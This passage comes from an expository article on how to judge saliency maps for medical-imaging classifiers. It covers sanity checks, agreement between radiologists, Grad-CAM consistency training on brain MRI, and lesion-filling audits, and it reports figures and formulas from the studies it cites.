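Only XRAI, which divides the image into regions and scores them with Integrated Gradients, beat the average annotation significantly. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad located the disease better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

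The second test was the cascading reset from the 2018 sanity checks, with SSIM used to measure how similar the maps were. A method passed if its maps before and after the full reset were less alike than its maps for different X-rays. This threshold partly offsets the advantage noisy methods have, because their maps for different X-rays are also unlike each other. The table shows four of the eight methods.

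| Method | Collapsed lung: SSIM after reset | Collapsed lung: pass below | Pneumonia: SSIM after reset | Pneumonia: pass below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |

XRAI, the best localizer, clearly failed on both collections. It takes the borders of its regions from the X-ray, so the reset doesn't change them. On the collapsed-lung collection, guided backpropagation passed and the gradient failed, the reverse of the 2018 result, but both scores were so close to the pass mark that the difference means little. Guided backpropagation also stayed above its pass mark until the reset reached the bottom layer, which fits Nie and colleagues' finding that its maps depend mostly on the early layers.

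The last two tests also used SSIM, to compare maps from separately trained networks. The repeatability test compared maps from two copies of Inception v3, and the reproducibility test compared maps from Inception v3 and DenseNet121. XRAI scored highest on both tests. Its repeatability was 0.643 for collapsed lungs and 0.836 for pneumonia, while SmoothGrad scored 0.176 and 0.270.

A method can do well on these two tests by ignoring the network. Two networks may reach the same diagnosis from different clues, so faithful maps of them should differ, and Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires the maps to match. XRAI therefore did best on three tests that a program could pass by analysing the X-ray alone, and failed the remaining one, which requires using the network.

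No method passed all four tests. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate disease train a network for that task. Their study covered only chest X-rays and two network designs. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) later applied four such criteria to X-rays of the arm and hand and concluded that the maps are not trustworthy as explanations.

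### How well do radiologists match each other?

A low localization score is easier to interpret if we know how well a second expert would score. Saporta, Gui and colleagues measured this in 2022, in the study Harvard Medical School describes. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists drew their own outlines and marked the single most representative point of each finding. The researchers scored these three radiologists and seven saliency methods against the first two radiologists' outlines, using intersection over union and the hit rate from the pointing game.

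Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 was generally the best combination of method and network. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 24.0 percent below the radiologists' in relative terms, and its hit rate was 29.4 percent below. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76.2 percent below the radiologists'. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid is the cause, since 14 by 14 cells have to cover an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

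The radiologists often disagreed about borders as well. Their best average overlap with the reference outlines was 0.720, for enlarged hearts. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice theirs. Grad-CAM did not beat them on hit rate, probably because two experts can point to the same spot while drawing its edge differently. Reference outlines therefore depend partly on who draws them.

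Localization could be poor even when the classifier was accurate. The classifier detected devices such as pacemakers and tubes very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but Grad-CAM's highest-valued pixel fell on the device only 35.5 percent of the time.

Saporta and colleagues also report that Grad-CAM's overlap rose with the classifier's confidence (rank correlation 0.285 over all findings), and suggest that maps may be safer to use when confidence is high. Some of this correlation may come from the scoring. They blanked the whole map when the predicted probability fell below a chosen cut-off, so a low-confidence prediction of a real finding could get zero overlap whatever its map had shown. The hit rate, scored without that step, rose with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

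Grad-CAM looks less impressive on a test that uses the classifier instead of an outline. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the highest-ranked parts of chest X-rays and measured how well they preserved the classifier's prediction. A variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.735, a random selection 0.683 and Grad-CAM 0.594. The paper had judged Grad-CAM's maps more focused by eye, and it advises caution about the test, which is reasonable because scattered pixels may preserve more of the overall picture than one compact patch. But the maps' appearance can't settle which method is better either.

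### Training a model for better-placed maps

If saliency maps miss the lesion, researchers can change how the model is trained. Some methods penalise saliency outside the annotated region during training, so the localization score partly measures how well training achieved that objective. *Beyond Classification* (2026) instead proposes a form of pre-training meant to make a model use the lesion as its evidence, because models may otherwise exploit scanner artefacts or image borders.

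Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied a method that uses no outlines in training. Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC) is based on the idea that if a scan is flipped, its map should flip too. Let $g(x_i)$ be the Grad-CAM map of scan $x_i$, and $T_i$ a random crop and possible flip. For a batch of $n$ scans, the extra term in the training objective is

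$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is 0.5. The numerator compares the transformed map of the original scan with the map of the transformed scan. The denominator adds comparisons with other scans' maps, so a network can't get a low loss by giving every scan the same map. With two scans, similarities of 0.9 to the scan's own map and 0.3 to the other scan's map give a loss of 0.26. If both are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. The formula has no term for tumours, so a network that always relied on the edge of the skull could still get a low loss.

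Akter and colleagues used the dataset that Wallis and Buvat had criticised. It has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with a meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour. Experienced radiologists had outlined the tumours. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with and without CGC, in five rounds that each held out different patients for testing. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the rounds.

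| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Highest pixel on the tumour | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Share of total score on the tumour | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

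IROF (iterative removal of features) divides the scan into about 70 regions, removes them in order of their average saliency, and records how much the class's probability falls.

Both localization scores rose overall and for each of the three tumour types. Among the faithfulness tests, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same, though the changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the typical variation between rounds. The faithfulness results were also mixed within tumour types. For meningiomas, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 while deletion and IROF improved. For gliomas, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92 while IROF fell from 0.42 to 0.39.

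This supports the title's claim that better localization doesn't establish better faithfulness, but it doesn't show that faithfulness stayed the same, because insertion and deletion scores depend on how one alters the image. The study used one dataset, one network design, one saliency method and one random seed, so the five rounds show how results vary between patients but not between training runs. Akter and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from small differences. They didn't measure whether the maps had become more consistent under flipping, the one property that CGC trains for, and showed only selected examples.

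Another kind of training gave a similar result. Angelakis trained a small medical classifier to keep its saliency maps stable and found that the maps resisted noise better but didn't improve on every measure of explanation quality. The image collections had no outlines to compare the maps with, so Angelakis made no claim about localization.

### A wrong map, or a model that used something else?

A low localization score does not by itself show that a saliency map is wrong. Under ordinary training, the network classified 94.87 percent of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the map's highest-valued pixel landed on the tumour only 7.13 percent of the time. Grad-CAM may have misplaced the evidence the network used, or the network may have recognised the slice from the anatomy around the tumour, as Wallis and Buvat's finding would suggest.

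The faithfulness scores seem to support the second explanation. IROF was 0.91 and deletion 0.07, so the network's confidence fell sharply soon after the highlighted regions were removed, although these were rarely the tumour. But confidence in this class may fall sharply when almost any part of the scan is removed. The low insertion score of 0.43 is consistent with this, since the probability recovered only slowly as the highlighted pixels were restored. Removing regions in random order would help to distinguish these two possibilities. Akter and colleagues leave open whether the network used anything outside the tumour.

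Saporta and colleagues face the same ambiguity with chest X-rays and consider it difficult or impossible to tell from a low score whether the classifier or the map has failed.

One can find out by testing the classifier separately from the map. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography, fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and records how far the classifier's score falls. Filling in part of a scan may disturb the classifier even where there is no disease, so the audit does the same to as many as five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If $s$ is the score, $x_{-L}$ the image without the lesion and $x_{-R_k}$ the image with region $k$ filled in, the lesion-specific reliance is

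$$\mathrm{LSR} = \big(s(x) - s(x_{-L})\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s(x) - s(x_{-R_k})\big)$$

Suppose the classifier's score is 3.0, and it falls to 1.0 when the lesion is filled in and to 2.8 on average when control regions of the same shape are filled in. The reliance is then 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the classifier evidently used the lesion, and a map that highlights only the opposite side of the breast omits important evidence. If the reliance is near zero, the next step is to fill in the region that the map highlights, again with controls of the same shape. A large drop in the score would mean that the map highlights a real shortcut.

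A result near zero alone is not conclusive. A classifier that uses both a collapsed lung and a chest drain may stay confident when it loses either one, so one would also have to remove both together. The method of removal also matters. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends hiding patches from a vision transformer's attention mechanism instead of painting over them, but few medical studies do this yet.

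The mammography audit also checks whether the images themselves explain differences in localization scores. Small spots may stand out less in dense breast tissue, which could lower a saliency method's score even if the method describes the classifier equally well in every breast. The audit therefore computes a map of conspicuous spots without using the classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of each image from a lightly blurred one. If a saliency method's results differ between groups of images by more than this map's do, the images alone don't explain the difference.

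Researchers don't need a model's weights to test whether its saliency maps are disconnected from its predictions. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays so slightly that experts had difficulty picking out the altered ones. A commercial prototype's area under the ROC curve fell by 8.6 percent, but its saliency maps did not change. If such a map lies on the lesion, it will keep its localization score while the diagnosis gets worse.

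The lesion-filling test would suit Akter and colleagues' two networks. CGC changed the network as well as its maps, so the higher pointing score could mean that the new network relies more on tumours. That would improve the model even if its maps were no more faithful than before. Alternatively, training may have changed where the maps point without changing the evidence the network uses, as Heo and colleagues did deliberately. Filling in the tumours and comparing how far the two networks' scores drop would help to show which happened.
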